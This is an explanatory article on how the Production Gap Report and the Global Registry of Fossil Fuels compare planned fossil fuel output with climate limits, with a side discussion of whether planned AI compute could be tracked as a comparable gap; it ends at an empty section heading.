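# Tracking planned fossil fuel production against climate limits, and whether planned AI compute could be tracked the same way

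## What are planned production and planned compute, and why track them?

The production gap is the difference between the coal, oil and gas that governments plan to extract and the amount consistent with a given limit on global warming. Researchers have published estimates of it since 2019. The idea belongs to supply-side policy, which limits the production of something harmful rather than demand for it. AI also has physical inputs, chiefly specialized chips and the electricity to run them, and some people who want to limit AI hope to do so by limiting those inputs. Whether a similar measure could work for planned AI hardware depends on what the measure includes.

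### Temperature goals without limits on extraction

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Article 2 sets the goal of holding the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels, while trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. To help meet this goal, each country submits a pledge every five years, called a "nationally determined contribution", that sets out what it intends to do about its emissions. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) keeps a public registry of these pledges.

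The Paris Agreement puts no limit on how much fuel a country may extract. Fossil Fuel Treaty's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the words coal, oil and gas do not appear in the Agreement, which is correct except for "gas" in "greenhouse gas". Each country answers only for the emissions on its own territory, so a producer can keep its pledge and still export more coal or oil every year. The yearly UN climate conferences have made little progress on this since. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments agreed to "transition away from fossil fuels". COP31, in Antalya in November 2026, ended without agreement on a proposed pact, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the pact lacked clear references to fossil fuels.

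Researchers convert a warming limit into a quantity of fuel using a carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it is likely to pass that limit. Christiana Figueres, who led the UN climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, wrote in the foreword to SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD's *The Production Gap Report 2025* (2025) that the budget for 1.5°C might run out in just over three years at current emissions.

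The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) and five partners, including the UN Environment Programme, wrote the first edition of that series, *The Production Gap Report* (2019). According to Climate Analytics (2019), another of the partners, they modelled it on the UN's yearly Emissions Gap Report and wanted it to bring fossil fuel supply into the international debate. According to the key findings of the latest edition, on the Production Gap Report's *2025 Report* (2025) page, planned fossil fuel production for 2030 is more than double what the 1.5°C goal allows.

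Most climate policy aims to reduce demand for fossil fuels, through carbon prices, efficiency standards or support for cleaner substitutes. Supply-side policy limits extraction. Newell and Simms (2019), in *Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty*, give the examples of New Zealand, France, Belize and Costa Rica, which had all put some kind of moratorium on oil exploration. The economic reason to use both kinds of policy is that if some countries agree to burn less fuel, its price falls, and countries outside the agreement have more reason to buy it. Asheim and Harstad, in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, show that the two would be interchangeable in an ideal world, but that each strengthens the other once countries can free-ride. Newell and Simms add a practical reason for supply-side policy, which is that production is easier to measure than emissions. The world's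 fuel comes from a fairly small number of large projects that satellites can see and whose operators already measure output for tax purposes, while emissions come from far more places.

One option is to count reserves, the known deposits that companies can extract profitably with present technology. Newell and Simms wanted a treaty process to start with reserves. Green and Kuch (2021), in *Counting carbon or counting coal*, examined how reserves figures are produced and advised against relying on them. Companies control the evaluation, which involves a good deal of expert judgement, so a company with something to gain can bias the figure. The figure also depends partly on climate policy. A strict new carbon price would make some deposits unprofitable, and they would no longer count as reserves even though the fuel was still in the ground. Green and Kuch preferred a combination of production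 volumes and infrastructure, because more outsiders can check them.

Planned production is the coal, oil and gas that a country will extract in future years according to its government's plans, targets or official projections. It describes future extraction more directly than reserves figures do, and it allows a government's energy plans to be compared with its climate promises. One weakness is that an official projection may be only a forecast that the government hasn't promised to meet.

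The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative wants to turn such comparisons into law. Amnesty International (2026), one of its supporters, describes a treaty with three pillars: an end to the expansion of oil, gas and coal, a wind-down of existing production led by wealthy countries, and a fair shift to renewable energy. Newell and Simms took this structure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also used that treaty to argue for an inventory, since stopping the spread of nuclear weapons required a stocktake of who had what. The campaign's 2021 briefing note, Fossil Fuel Treaty's *A Global Registry of Fossil Fuels*, said the public had no comprehensive, standardized and government-verified source on fossil fuels in the ground and their extraction. The resulting registry, which Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *About Us* describes as an open repository, expresses production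 as carbon dioxide. Thirty countries, all from the Global South, were developing the treaty in November 2026, according to Fossil Fuel Treaty's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the calculating capacity of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Algorithms specify which operations to perform on the data, and the chips perform them.

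The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies bought in very large numbers from 2023, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) of these per second at the level of precision common in training. A person with a pocket calculator, doing one operation every second without a break, would need about 32 million years to do as many.

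Companies use many kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and several generations from Nvidia, so counting chips is not enough to measure compute. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100. Dividing power by compute for four of the largest sites, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, gives about 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly the power of a microwave oven running continuously.

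Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other (usually within 10 km) that share a hardware owner or an operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The sites on its list range from those that draw less than 50 megawatts, about enough for Albany, New York, to those that draw more than 1,000, about enough for San Diego. The 96 sites have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads, compared with a peak demand of 11 gigawatts for all of New York City. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so even at the low end the sites would use nearly 12 gigawatts.

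A data center's electricity use is only a rough guide to its compute. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts, but ranks third by compute, with 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws less power but holds 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Anyone who estimates planned compute from power supply alone will rank the sites wrongly and may get the total wrong too.

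A training run is the process of producing an AI model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) on data, for weeks or months at large scale. The amount of calculation in a run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed they actually sustain, times the duration. Take 50,000 H100-equivalents that run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and sustain 40 percent of their speed on paper:

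50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If each chip draws a kilowatt, those chips would draw 50 megawatts together, so the run would use about as much electricity as Albany does in the same three months.

"Planned compute" can mean either the capacity of the data centers that companies intend to build, counted in H100-equivalents, or the work in the training runs they intend to carry out, counted in FLOP. An oil company's pumping capacity similarly differs from the barrels it sells, although an oil well has only one product. Epoch AI notes that companies may use a data center to experiment on, train or deploy models, and the building looks the same in each case.

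### Why compute looks like a point of control

People who want to limit AI have few ways to do so. Anyone with a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues used this contrast to make the fullest early case for intervening through compute, and they gave four properties that make it suitable. It is detectable, because large-scale training often needs thousands of chips in a big building with a heavy power supply. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can keep a chip from a buyer, which is much harder to do with an idea. Regulators can measure it, because chips have known speeds and operations can be added up. And its supply chain is very concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

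This resembles Newell and Simms's description of mines and wells as a small number of large, visible sites run by competent firms that already keep the figures. Sastry and colleagues instead compared compute with uranium, and devoted an appendix to the comparison.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" argues that control over compute could help governments see how AI is developing, influence who builds what, and enforce rules. The paper is not a call to limit AI. Several of its writers worked at OpenAI, and they disagreed about which measures, if any, would be desirable. One mild example is using public information about compute to estimate what a company or country can do now and later, which is close to the purpose of a public tracker of planned data centers. More drastic examples include an international registry of AI chips, a deliberate change in the overall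 pace of AI progress, and physical limits on how many chips can work together.

They also acknowledged drawbacks. Monitoring could expose private data and commercial secrets, and whoever controlled the chips would have a lot of power. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computation and number of chips needed for any given capability, so limits set in FLOP or numbers of chips become less effective over time. Some specialized models could be dangerous with very little compute. Strict controls would also give companies and countries a reason to smuggle chips or build a supply chain beyond the reach of those controls. The argument for focusing on compute is therefore strongest for the largest general-purpose models, and the authors advised leaving small-scale computing alone.

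### What a gap measure needs

Once the figures exist, the gap is easy to calculate by subtracting the production a climate target allows from planned production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target leaves room for 240 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal in one year. A tonne of typical hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned, so the target allows 100 million tonnes of coal. If governments plan to mine 150 million tonnes, the gap is 50 million tonnes, and plans exceed the limit by half.

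Calculating that gap requires a count of what governments plan, an agreed limit, and a way to convert what is counted into the harm it causes. Green and Kuch's definition of an accountability framework also requires norms that settle who is responsible for what, measurement that outsiders can check, and institutions or practices that impose consequences for non-compliance. In climate policy, they expect little from formal enforcement and more from pressure by other states, the press and protesters. A published gap can at best help these groups apply that pressure.

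Fossil fuels meet all three conditions fairly well. Many producer governments publish plans or projections, nearly every government has accepted the Paris temperature goals, and the chemistry of burning coal is well understood. People can disagree widely about how to divide a carbon budget among countries and fuels while still sharing the same goal.

For AI, the counterpart would be a compute gap, the difference between planned compute and what an agreed cap would allow. Epoch AI's list of sites suggests that planned compute can be partly counted, though the list covers buildings rather than training runs. Compute caps exist only in proposals, and they aren't based on an international goal, as carbon budgets are based on the Paris goals.

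The conversion from compute to harm may be the hardest to supply. Sastry and colleagues cite research finding that models' general performance improves predictably with more compute, so compute gives some indication of what a model will be able to do. But better performance doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and the performance achieved with a given amount of compute changes over time. A tonne of coal will hold the same carbon in 2035 as it does now, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP will probably produce a much more capable model by then.

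## How does the Production Gap Report compare government plans with climate limits?

To calculate the gap, the Production Gap Report estimates two pathways for world fossil fuel production in each year up to 2050. The government plans and projections pathway is production if producer countries follow their plans, and the 1.5°C-consistent pathway is production that would keep warming to 1.5°C. The report also estimates a pathway for 2°C. In the latest edition, from September 2025, planned production for 2030 is about 120 percent above the 1.5°C pathway and 77 percent above the 2°C pathway.

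The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI)'s *Online Appendix to the 2023 Production Gap Report* (2023) describes the method in the most detail. SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD used the same method for the next edition in 2025, with plans updated to August of that year.

### Adding up the plans

The Production Gap Report covers 20 major producers and uses what each government, or a body close to it, has published about future output. In 2023 the researchers found usable figures for every country except South Africa. The other 19 produced around 80 percent of the world's fossil fuels in 2021, by energy content. Coverage is much better for coal than for oil or gas. The nine countries with coal projections mined 93 percent of the world's coal, while those with oil projections produced 74 percent of its oil and those with gas projections 72 percent of its gas.

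Governments publish these figures in tonnes, barrels, cubic metres or cubic feet. The researchers convert them to exajoules, a unit of energy, because climate scenarios use that unit for fossil fuel supply. (A million barrels of oil a day for a year comes to about 1.9 exajoules.) The conversion allows for fuel quality. A million tonnes of Australian coal count as 0.025 exajoules, but the same amount of Indian coal counts as 0.015 because it contains less energy.

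The Production Gap Report excludes extracted fuel that never reaches a customer. Brazilian producers pump much of their gas back underground, burn it off or use it themselves, so the report lowers the government's projection of Brazil's gas output by 52 percent. It lowers Australia's coal figure by 20 percent because about a fifth of what miners dig up isn't saleable.

Few of the plans run to 2050. India's coal projections stop in 2030, Australia's stop in 2035, and the only figure for Qatar's gas is for 2027. To fill in the later years, the Production Gap Report uses the Stated Policies Scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which models energy supply and demand under policies that governments already have in place or are developing. If a country's output of a fuel falls by a tenth between 2035 and 2040 in that scenario, the report lowers the country's own figure by a tenth over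 the same years. The report describes this choice as cautious because total planned production is higher than production in the IEA scenario. The extension matters most for the 2040 and 2050 results. Only a few countries, including Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, need it for 2030, the year of the headline results.

### Scaling up to the world

To estimate production plans for the whole world, including countries whose plans are missing, the Production Gap Report divides the covered countries' combined plans for each fuel by their projected share of world production in each year. The shares come from the same IEA scenario. For 2030, they are 91 percent for coal, 76 percent for oil and 74 percent for gas.

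As an illustration, suppose that the oil plans for 2030 add up to 150 exajoules (EJ), which is an invented figure:

150 EJ ÷ 0.76 ≈ 197 EJ

That is roughly 104 million barrels a day. To add oil to coal and gas, the researchers convert each fuel into greenhouse gas emissions, counted in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. For oil the factor is 0.069 billion tonnes per exajoule:

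197 EJ × 0.069 ≈ 13.6 billion tonnes

The factor is 0.098 for coal and 0.058 for gas. These factors include emissions from extracting the fuel, such as methane, and from burning it, and they allow for the part of the fuel that ends up in products such as plastics. They are world averages for 2016 to 2020, and the researchers apply them to every future year.

According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Production Gap Report 2023* (2023), planned oil production in 2030 exceeds the limit by 49 exajoules, or 29 percent. That implies planned production of about 218 exajoules and a limit of about 169. In the illustration, planned oil production would exceed the same limit by only about 17 percent.

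### Setting the limit

The limits come from computer models of energy, land use and the economy that calculate the cheapest way to keep warming below a chosen level. Each resulting scenario includes the amount of coal, oil and gas the world uses each year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, collected hundreds of these scenarios for its Sixth Assessment Report, and the Production Gap Report selects from that collection. For 1.5°C, it starts with 97 scenarios that have a better than even chance of keeping warming to that level in 2100, with little or no "overshoot" (a temporary rise above the limit). For 2°C, it starts with 310 scenarios that have a better than two-thirds chance of never exceeding the limit.

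The Production Gap Report then excludes scenarios that rely too much on removing carbon dioxide from the air. A scenario can include more oil use in 2030 if it assumes that people will remove the carbon dioxide later, by planting forests or by burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Both methods need a lot of land. Based on a review of what would be sustainable, the report excludes any scenario that removes an average of more than 3.6 billion tonnes a year through forests, or more than 5 billion through bioenergy with storage, between 2040 and 2060.

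A similar filter applies to all carbon capture and storage, whether the carbon dioxide comes from a power station, a bioenergy plant or the open air. It excludes scenarios that exceed 8.6 billion tonnes a year by mid-century, an estimate of what investors could finance given practical constraints that most models leave out. This limit is still generous, because it allows capacity to grow more than 800 times from its 2023 level, when projects that captured carbon dioxide purely to store it could handle less than 0.01 billion tonnes a year.

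The researchers also exclude scenarios with delayed action. In these, countries follow their existing policies or pledges until 2030 and only then begin coordinated cuts, so production in 2030 is high by design. Finally, the researchers require emissions of all greenhouse gases to reach net zero by 2100, because temperatures would then start to fall. However, they accept scenarios that miss net zero if their emissions in 2030 and 2050 are lower than the median of those that reach it.

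This leaves 36 of the 97 scenarios for 1.5°C and 64 of the 310 for 2°C. The limit for each fuel in each year is the median of the remaining scenarios for that temperature goal, so half of them have production above the limit.

### What the 2025 edition found

In the 2025 edition, planned production for 2030 exceeds the median 1.5°C pathway by 500 percent for coal, 31 percent for oil and 92 percent for gas. For 2°C, the figures are 330 percent for coal, 16 percent for oil and 33 percent for gas, according to Climate & Capitalism's *1.5º out of reach* (2025), which reprints most of the executive summary. Seventeen of the 20 countries plan to produce more of at least one fuel in 2030 than they do now, and 11 have raised their plans for at least one fuel since 2023.

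It may seem odd that a total of 120 percent can include coal at 500 percent. The 2023 edition makes the relationship easier to see, because the researchers published the gaps in exajoules as well as percentages. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate amounts behind them for 2030:

| Fuel | 1.5°C pathway (EJ) | Planned (EJ) | Planned above pathway | Excess emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
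| Coal | 33 | 183 | 460% | 14.7 |
| Oil | 169 | 218 | 29% | 3.4 |
| Gas | 93 | 169 | 82% | 4.4 |

The excess emissions add up to about 22 billion tonnes, compared with the 20 billion that the pathway allows, which gives the 110 percent in the 2023 headline. Coal accounts for about two-thirds of the excess. But the pathway allows so little coal in 2030 that even a moderate amount of extra mining exceeds it by a huge percentage, and for the same reason coal's percentage has little weight in the total. Replacing the percentages in the table with those from 2025, while keeping the same pathway, gives a total of about 121 percent, which agrees with the published figure.

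The small base also makes the coal percentage very sensitive to changes in planned production. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, planned coal production for 2030 rose by 7 percent, which raised the excess from 460 to 500 percent. Planned gas production rose by 5 percent.

The totals measure emissions, although the headlines refer to "fossil fuels". Measured in energy, the 2023 excess would have been a little over 90 percent instead of 110 percent, because coal releases more greenhouse gas per exajoule than oil or gas.

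The 2023 edition appears to contain an error. It gives the 2030 gas gap for 2°C as both 53 exajoules and 26 percent, but with planned gas at about 169 exajoules, a gap of 53 exajoules would be about 46 percent. The percentage is probably right, since it fits both the total and the 33 percent in the 2025 edition.

The main result is that governments plan to produce 120 percent more fossil fuels than 1.5°C allows, but many people have misquoted it. If the limit were 100 tonnes, the plans would total 220 tonnes. The press release, Stockholm Environment Institute's *Governments’ fossil fuel production plans continue to steer world further from Paris* (2025), has the awkward phrase "about more than double (120%) the volume". On the institute's web page for the edition, SEI, Climate Analytics and IISD wrote that governments plan "120% the volume" of fossil fuels that 1.5°C allows, which would be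 only 120 tonnes, although a caption on the same page is correct. The news site Common Dreams repeated the incorrect sentence.

The Production Gap Report compares an estimate of planned global production, scaled up from 19 countries, with a global limit. E&E News' *World leaders pledged to cut fossil fuel production. They’re doing the opposite* (2025) mistakenly attributed the resulting figure to those countries alone, reporting that the top 19 producers plan to extract 120 percent more than the 1.5°C goal allows.

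### Five editions since 2019

SEI and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) have published every edition of the series with a changing group of partners. These have been Climate Analytics, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the think tanks ODI and E3G, and CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre.

| Edition | Publishers | Above 1.5°C in 2030 | Above 2°C in 2030 | By fuel, above 1.5°C |
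|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SEI, IISD, ODI, Climate Analytics, CICERO, UNEP | 120% | 53% | coal 280% |
| 2020 | SEI, IISD, ODI, E3G, UNEP | special report, no full update | | |
| 2021 | SEI, IISD, ODI, E3G, UNEP | 110% | 45% | coal 240%, oil 57%, gas 71% |
| 2023 | SEI, Climate Analytics, E3G, IISD, UNEP | 110% | 69% | coal 460%, oil 29%, gas 82% |
| 2025 | SEI, Climate Analytics, IISD | 120% | 77% | coal 500%, oil 31%, gas 92% |

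The 2019 figures are from the Production Gap Report's *2019 Report* (2019), and the 2021 figures are from a press release on the UNFCCC website. The 2020 row has no percentages because, according to the Production Gap Report's *The Production Gap* (2021), the 2021 analysis was the first full update since 2019.

UNEP co-published every edition up to 2023 but isn't among the publishers of the 2025 edition, which gives no reason for the change. Some writers still credit the 2025 edition to the UN. Age of Transformation's *When the boom hits the wall*, for example, calls it the "United Nations Production Gap Report 2025" and cites UNEP as the lead author. The 120 percent figure can be quoted as a UN finding for 2019, but not for 2025.

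The 2025 edition was still the latest on the project's website in September 2026. New editions have come out every two years since 2021, so the next would be due in 2027.

The Production Gap Report changed several parts of its calculation between 2021 and 2023, so the dip in the gap after 2019 and its later return to the starting level can't be read as a simple trend. The 2023 edition added plans from four more countries (Colombia, Kuwait, Nigeria and Qatar) and extended the analysis from 2040 to 2050. It replaced scenarios from a 2018 IPCC report with those from the Sixth Assessment Report, and introduced the filters on total carbon storage, delayed action and net zero. It also began to count emissions from extraction, where earlier editions had counted only carbon dioxide from burning the fuel.

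Changing the scenarios can greatly affect the gap for an individual fuel. The excess for oil fell from 57 to 29 percent, mainly because the new scenarios let oil decline a little more slowly. The same scenarios phase out coal faster, which explains slightly more than half of the increase in the coal gap for 2030. The rest came from higher government projections, mainly China's. The source documents also change between editions. The gas gap for 2040 shrank slightly in 2023, partly because the researchers had switched to a different source for Saudi Arabia.

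Most of these changes cancelled out in the total. The Production Gap Report recalculated the 2021 results in the new units, and the overall gap differed from the 2023 one by no more than 1 to 3 billion tonnes a year. The report describes the gap as largely unchanged since 2019, which seems fair for 1.5°C. For 2°C, the jump from 45 to 69 percent is a poor measure of what governments did, because the new filters affected that pathway particularly strongly.

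Readers can take only the change from 2023 to 2025 more or less at face value, since the method stayed the same. A slower decline in Chinese coal caused much of it, according to The Public's Radio's *Leaders promised to cut climate pollution then doubled down on fossil fuels*. Inside Climate News' *Top Fossil Fuel Producing Nations Plan to Blow Past Climate Targets* also cites a higher outlook for gas in some of the top producers, and lists China and the United States among the countries behind the overall increase.

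### How many of the plans are really plans?

For several of the largest producers, the "plans" are forecasts or company outlooks. China mined about 53 percent of the world's coal in 2021, by energy content, but its government publishes no official projections of fossil fuel production. The Production Gap Report instead uses outlooks from the research institutes of two state-owned oil companies, CNPC and Sinopec. The outlooks project China's coal consumption rather than its production, so the report uses projected imports to estimate production and averages the results from the two companies. Coal is the largest part of the gap, and the largest national contribution to it is therefore estimated indirectly from oil company outlooks.

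For Saudi oil, the Stockholm Environment Institute appendix lists a 2021 prospectus by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The researchers average two scenarios from it, one in which demand levels off and one with a faster energy transition. For the United States, they use the "reference" case of the Energy Information Administration, a government statistics agency, which projects production under existing laws and sets no targets. The figure for oil in the United Arab Emirates assumes that production will grow in line with the state company's capacity target, although oil exporters often leave some capacity idle. Mexico's energy ministry hadn't updated its long-term projections since 2018, and they had already failed to match actual production, so the researchers applied the projected yearly changes to Mexico's actual 2021 production.

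The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote to the 2023 edition, which says the published figures have "varying levels of detail, certainty, and intent", and the name of their pathway refers to projections as well as plans. They defend the Chinese sources on the grounds that state companies dominate production there, that both institutes are closely involved in policymaking, and that their scenarios now match China's goal of carbon neutrality by 2060. They also argue that published figures have effects of their own, because companies and officials use them to justify investment in new mines and wells.

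That defence works reasonably well for China and Saudi Arabia, where the state owns the companies that extract the fuel. It is weaker for the United States, where private companies decide how much to drill and the Energy Information Administration has no role in that decision. Calling the agency's projection a plan makes the US government look more deliberate than it may be, although federal leasing and tax policy do influence production.

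The plans may not be realistic. The first Production Gap Report noted that exporters such as Russia and Canada were counting on foreign buyers, while importers such as India and China were trying to produce more at home. These plans can't all succeed. Age of Transformation calls the projected growth a "paper boom". In the 2023 edition of the Production Gap Report, planned production between 2030 and 2050 was 11 to 16 percent higher than in the IEA scenario for existing policies. If the IEA is right about demand, some of the planned fuel won't be sold.

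A reader who trusts the IEA's forecast more than governments' plans would find a smaller gap, but still a very large one. In the 2023 edition, planned production for 2030 corresponds to about 43 billion tonnes of emissions. Subtracting the larger of those two differences leaves about 37 billion, still more than 80 percent above the 20 billion in the 1.5°C pathway.

The report also compares planned production with countries' own climate pledges, which may be more useful for holding governments to account. According to the Production Gap Report website, planned production in the 2025 edition exceeds the level implied by those pledges by 35 percent in 2030 and by 141 percent in 2050. A government can less easily object to its own pledge than to the median of 36 scenarios, which it never agreed to. Here too, though, the researchers depend on the IEA to translate pledges into amounts of fuel.

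### Countries with no figures

Dividing by a share to fill in the missing countries assumes that their plans differ from the IEA's expectations by the same percentage as the covered countries' plans. If the covered countries plan to produce 15 percent more oil than the IEA expects of them, the calculation puts all other countries 15 percent above the IEA's expectations too. Iran and Iraq, both major producers, are outside the group of 20, so the estimate doesn't reflect their actual intentions. India is in the group but had no projections for oil or gas. The Production Gap Report acknowledges the problem and says that better data would help, but that governments in the rest of the world don't readily publish it.

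Planned production would exceed the 1.5°C limit even if the missing countries all stopped extracting fossil fuels before 2030. If the 2030 shares are applied to the 2023 figures, the covered countries' plans alone correspond to about 35 billion tonnes of emissions, over 70 percent more than the 1.5°C pathway allows for the entire world. The missing countries do make the exact percentage less reliable, especially for oil and gas, where coverage is weakest.

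### How much depends on the scenarios?

The choice of scenarios affects the size of the gap most. In the 2023 edition, the middle half of the 1.5°C scenarios gave a total gap for 2030 of between 85 and 150 percent, and an oil gap of between 19 and 62 percent. The rise in the total gap from 110 to 120 percent in the 2025 edition is small by comparison, but it's still informative because it measures a change in plans against a fixed limit.

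That range covers only the scenarios that passed the filters. Of the 36 scenarios for 1.5°C, 27 come from two families of models, REMIND and MESSAGE, and another seven come from a third, WITCH. Many of the 36 are variants of one another. The median counts each scenario once, so a team that contributed a dozen variants influences the limit far more than a team that contributed one.

The gap is much smaller when measured against another respected scenario for the same temperature goal, the IEA's Net Zero by 2050. Coal production falls by 39 percent between 2020 and 2030 in that scenario, compared with 78 percent in the median 1.5°C pathway. Government plans in the 2023 edition had coal rising by 10 percent over the same decade, which would put planned coal about 80 percent above the IEA scenario (1.10 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.8), compared with 460 percent above the median pathway. The same rough calculation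 puts oil and gas each a little under 50 percent above the IEA scenario, and the total about 60 percent above it, compared with 110 percent above the median pathway.

A different but defensible limit could therefore make the headline gap nearly half as large. The choice of limit also affects which countries appear most responsible. Under the median pathway, coal dominates the gap, which makes China, India and Indonesia appear more responsible. Under the IEA scenario, the excess for oil is larger, and oil exporters appear more responsible. The models divide production among fuels by minimizing global cost, and a government that depends on coal could reasonably object that it had no part in deciding that coal should be cut first.

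The limit may also be too generous. Even after filtering, in the median 1.5°C pathway the world captures 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels by mid-century and removes more than 5 billion tonnes a year from the air. The Stockholm Environment Institute researchers note that around 80 percent of pilot carbon capture projects over the previous 30 years had failed. If capture and removal don't grow as modelled, the world would have to leave more fuel in the ground. The researchers therefore advise countries to aim, at a minimum, for almost no coal by 2040 and for oil and gas production three-quarters below the 2020 level by 2050.

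Another problem is that the scenarios assume countries started cutting emissions early in the 2020s, but production rose instead. The 2025 Production Gap Report warned that production in 2030 would probably exceed the 1.5°C levels even if countries began rapid cuts at once. In October 2026, UNEP concluded that the world could no longer meet the 1.5°C limit without overshoot, as reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). On the lowest path that UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with much more carbon removal.

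A path like that resembles the "high overshoot" scenarios that the 2023 Production Gap Report left out because they relied so heavily on carbon removal. If the next edition keeps the existing limit, it will compare plans with a path that the world can no longer follow. If it accepts scenarios with more overshoot, the limit for 2030 will probably rise and the gap will shrink, even if no government changes its plans.

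Comparing production with the carbon budget directly avoids having to choose scenarios and take their median. Oil Change International's *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) does this for existing oil, gas and coal projects, and finds that they would produce nearly seven times the emissions left in the budget. This figure can't be compared with the 120 percent, because it covers emissions over the projects' whole lives instead of one year, and leaves out projects that are still only planned. The budget also shrinks every year that the world burns fossil fuels, so the multiple can keep rising even if nobody opens another mine or well, and it can't be calculated once the budget reaches zero.

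## What does the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels record?

The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels also compares fuel with a carbon budget, but it starts from individual fields and mines instead of government plans. Carbon Tracker, a London think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, launched it on 19 September 2022 with data from Global Energy Monitor, a San Francisco organisation that tracks energy projects. According to Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, the registry then covered more than 50,000 fields in 89 countries and 75 percent of world production. *The first database tracking fossil fuels just went live* (Costley, 2022) gave the same percentage for reserves and emissions.

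Anyone can download the registry's data for free. Commercial databases hold similar information, but they charge for it and don't show where each number came from.

### Entries and sources

Each field's entry in the Global Registry of Fossil Fuels gives its name, country, fuel, total emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the latest year with data. Each country's page shows ten years of production for each fuel, the emissions from burning it and from its supply chain, and projections of production and emissions to 2040.

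Almost all the data come from what governments and companies already publish. Governments are by far the largest source of data on reserves, followed by company filings with regulators. Where no organized public dataset exists, the registry uses Global Energy Monitor's trackers of coal mines and of oil and gas fields. The registry also has national totals for 139 countries, which account for 99 percent of production.

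Users can trace each number in the registry to its source, but nobody has verified the source's numbers. Reserves are especially hard to verify because, as Green and Kuch pointed out, they depend on companies' own judgement. According to an older FAQ on the registry's development site, most governments have only the figures that companies gave them, and no verified global source exists.

### From barrels and tonnes to carbon dioxide

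The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels' *Emissions Methodology* takes its factors for burning oil and gas from the IPCC and applies them in two steps. A thousand tonnes of crude oil contain between 40.2 and 44.8 terajoules of energy, and each terajoule releases between 71.1 and 75.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, with an average of 73.3. The registry then allows for the 12 percent of oil that ends up in products such as plastics and asphalt. Using the middle of the energy range, a thousand tonnes of oil give:

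42.5 × 73.3 × 0.88 ≈ 2,740 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent

The largest source of emissions in the registry is Ghawar, an oil field in Saudi Arabia, at about 525 million tonnes a year. Dividing by 2.74 gives about 192 million tonnes of oil a year, or roughly 3.8 million barrels a day. The output would be somewhat lower if the 525 million tonnes also include supply-chain emissions. With the lowest and highest IPCC values, the same amount of oil would release between 480 and 570 million tonnes.

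The 12 percent is a US figure, which the registry applies to every country because no public national estimates exist. The treaty campaign's 2020 white paper on the registry cites another researcher's figure of about 8 percent. Using that figure instead would raise the estimated combustion emissions of every oil field by 4 to 5 percent.

The registry estimates emissions from the oil supply chain using national averages from OPGEE, a Stanford University model that takes up to 60 variables about how producers extract a crude oil. For gas, it combines two IEA datasets, one of which covers 1,155 projects. Sources other than methane, including energy use and pipelines, add an average of 38 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel of oil equivalent, the amount of gas with as much energy as a barrel of oil.

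Methane makes up 60 to 80 percent of the gas supply-chain total, depending on the period over which it is compared with carbon dioxide. It warms the air much more strongly but breaks down sooner, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 to 34 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years and 84 to 87 tonnes over 20 years. The registry's percentages imply a supply-chain total of about 95 kilograms per barrel equivalent over 100 years and 190 over 20 years, compared with roughly 340 kilograms from burning the gas. The choice of period considerably changes a gas field's estimated climate impact, and the registry lets users choose because the IPCC doesn't recommend either one.

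Coal is the hardest fuel to convert to emissions because its quality varies so much. The IPCC's range of conversion values is 18 percent wide for crude oil but 400 percent wide for lignite, a soft brown coal. To narrow the range for coal, the registry uses Global Energy Monitor's data on more than 2,300 mines, which produce over 90 percent of the world's coal. For each mine, the registry's model randomly selects one of nine IPCC values for that type of coal, then adds up the emissions of all the mines in the country. It repeats this 5,000 times and ranks the totals to find a likely range.

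High values picked for some mines partly cancel out low values picked for others, so the average range for a country shrinks to 25 percent. The range is still 74 percent for India and 72 percent for Germany, because both mine a lot of lignite. However, this method treats the error for each mine as independent. Mines in the same coalfield probably have similar coal, so the real uncertainty may be larger than these ranges.

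The registry also estimates the methane that escapes from working coal mines, based on their depth and type. It leaves out methane from abandoned mines and the carbon dioxide from running the mines.

### Reserves worth seven carbon budgets

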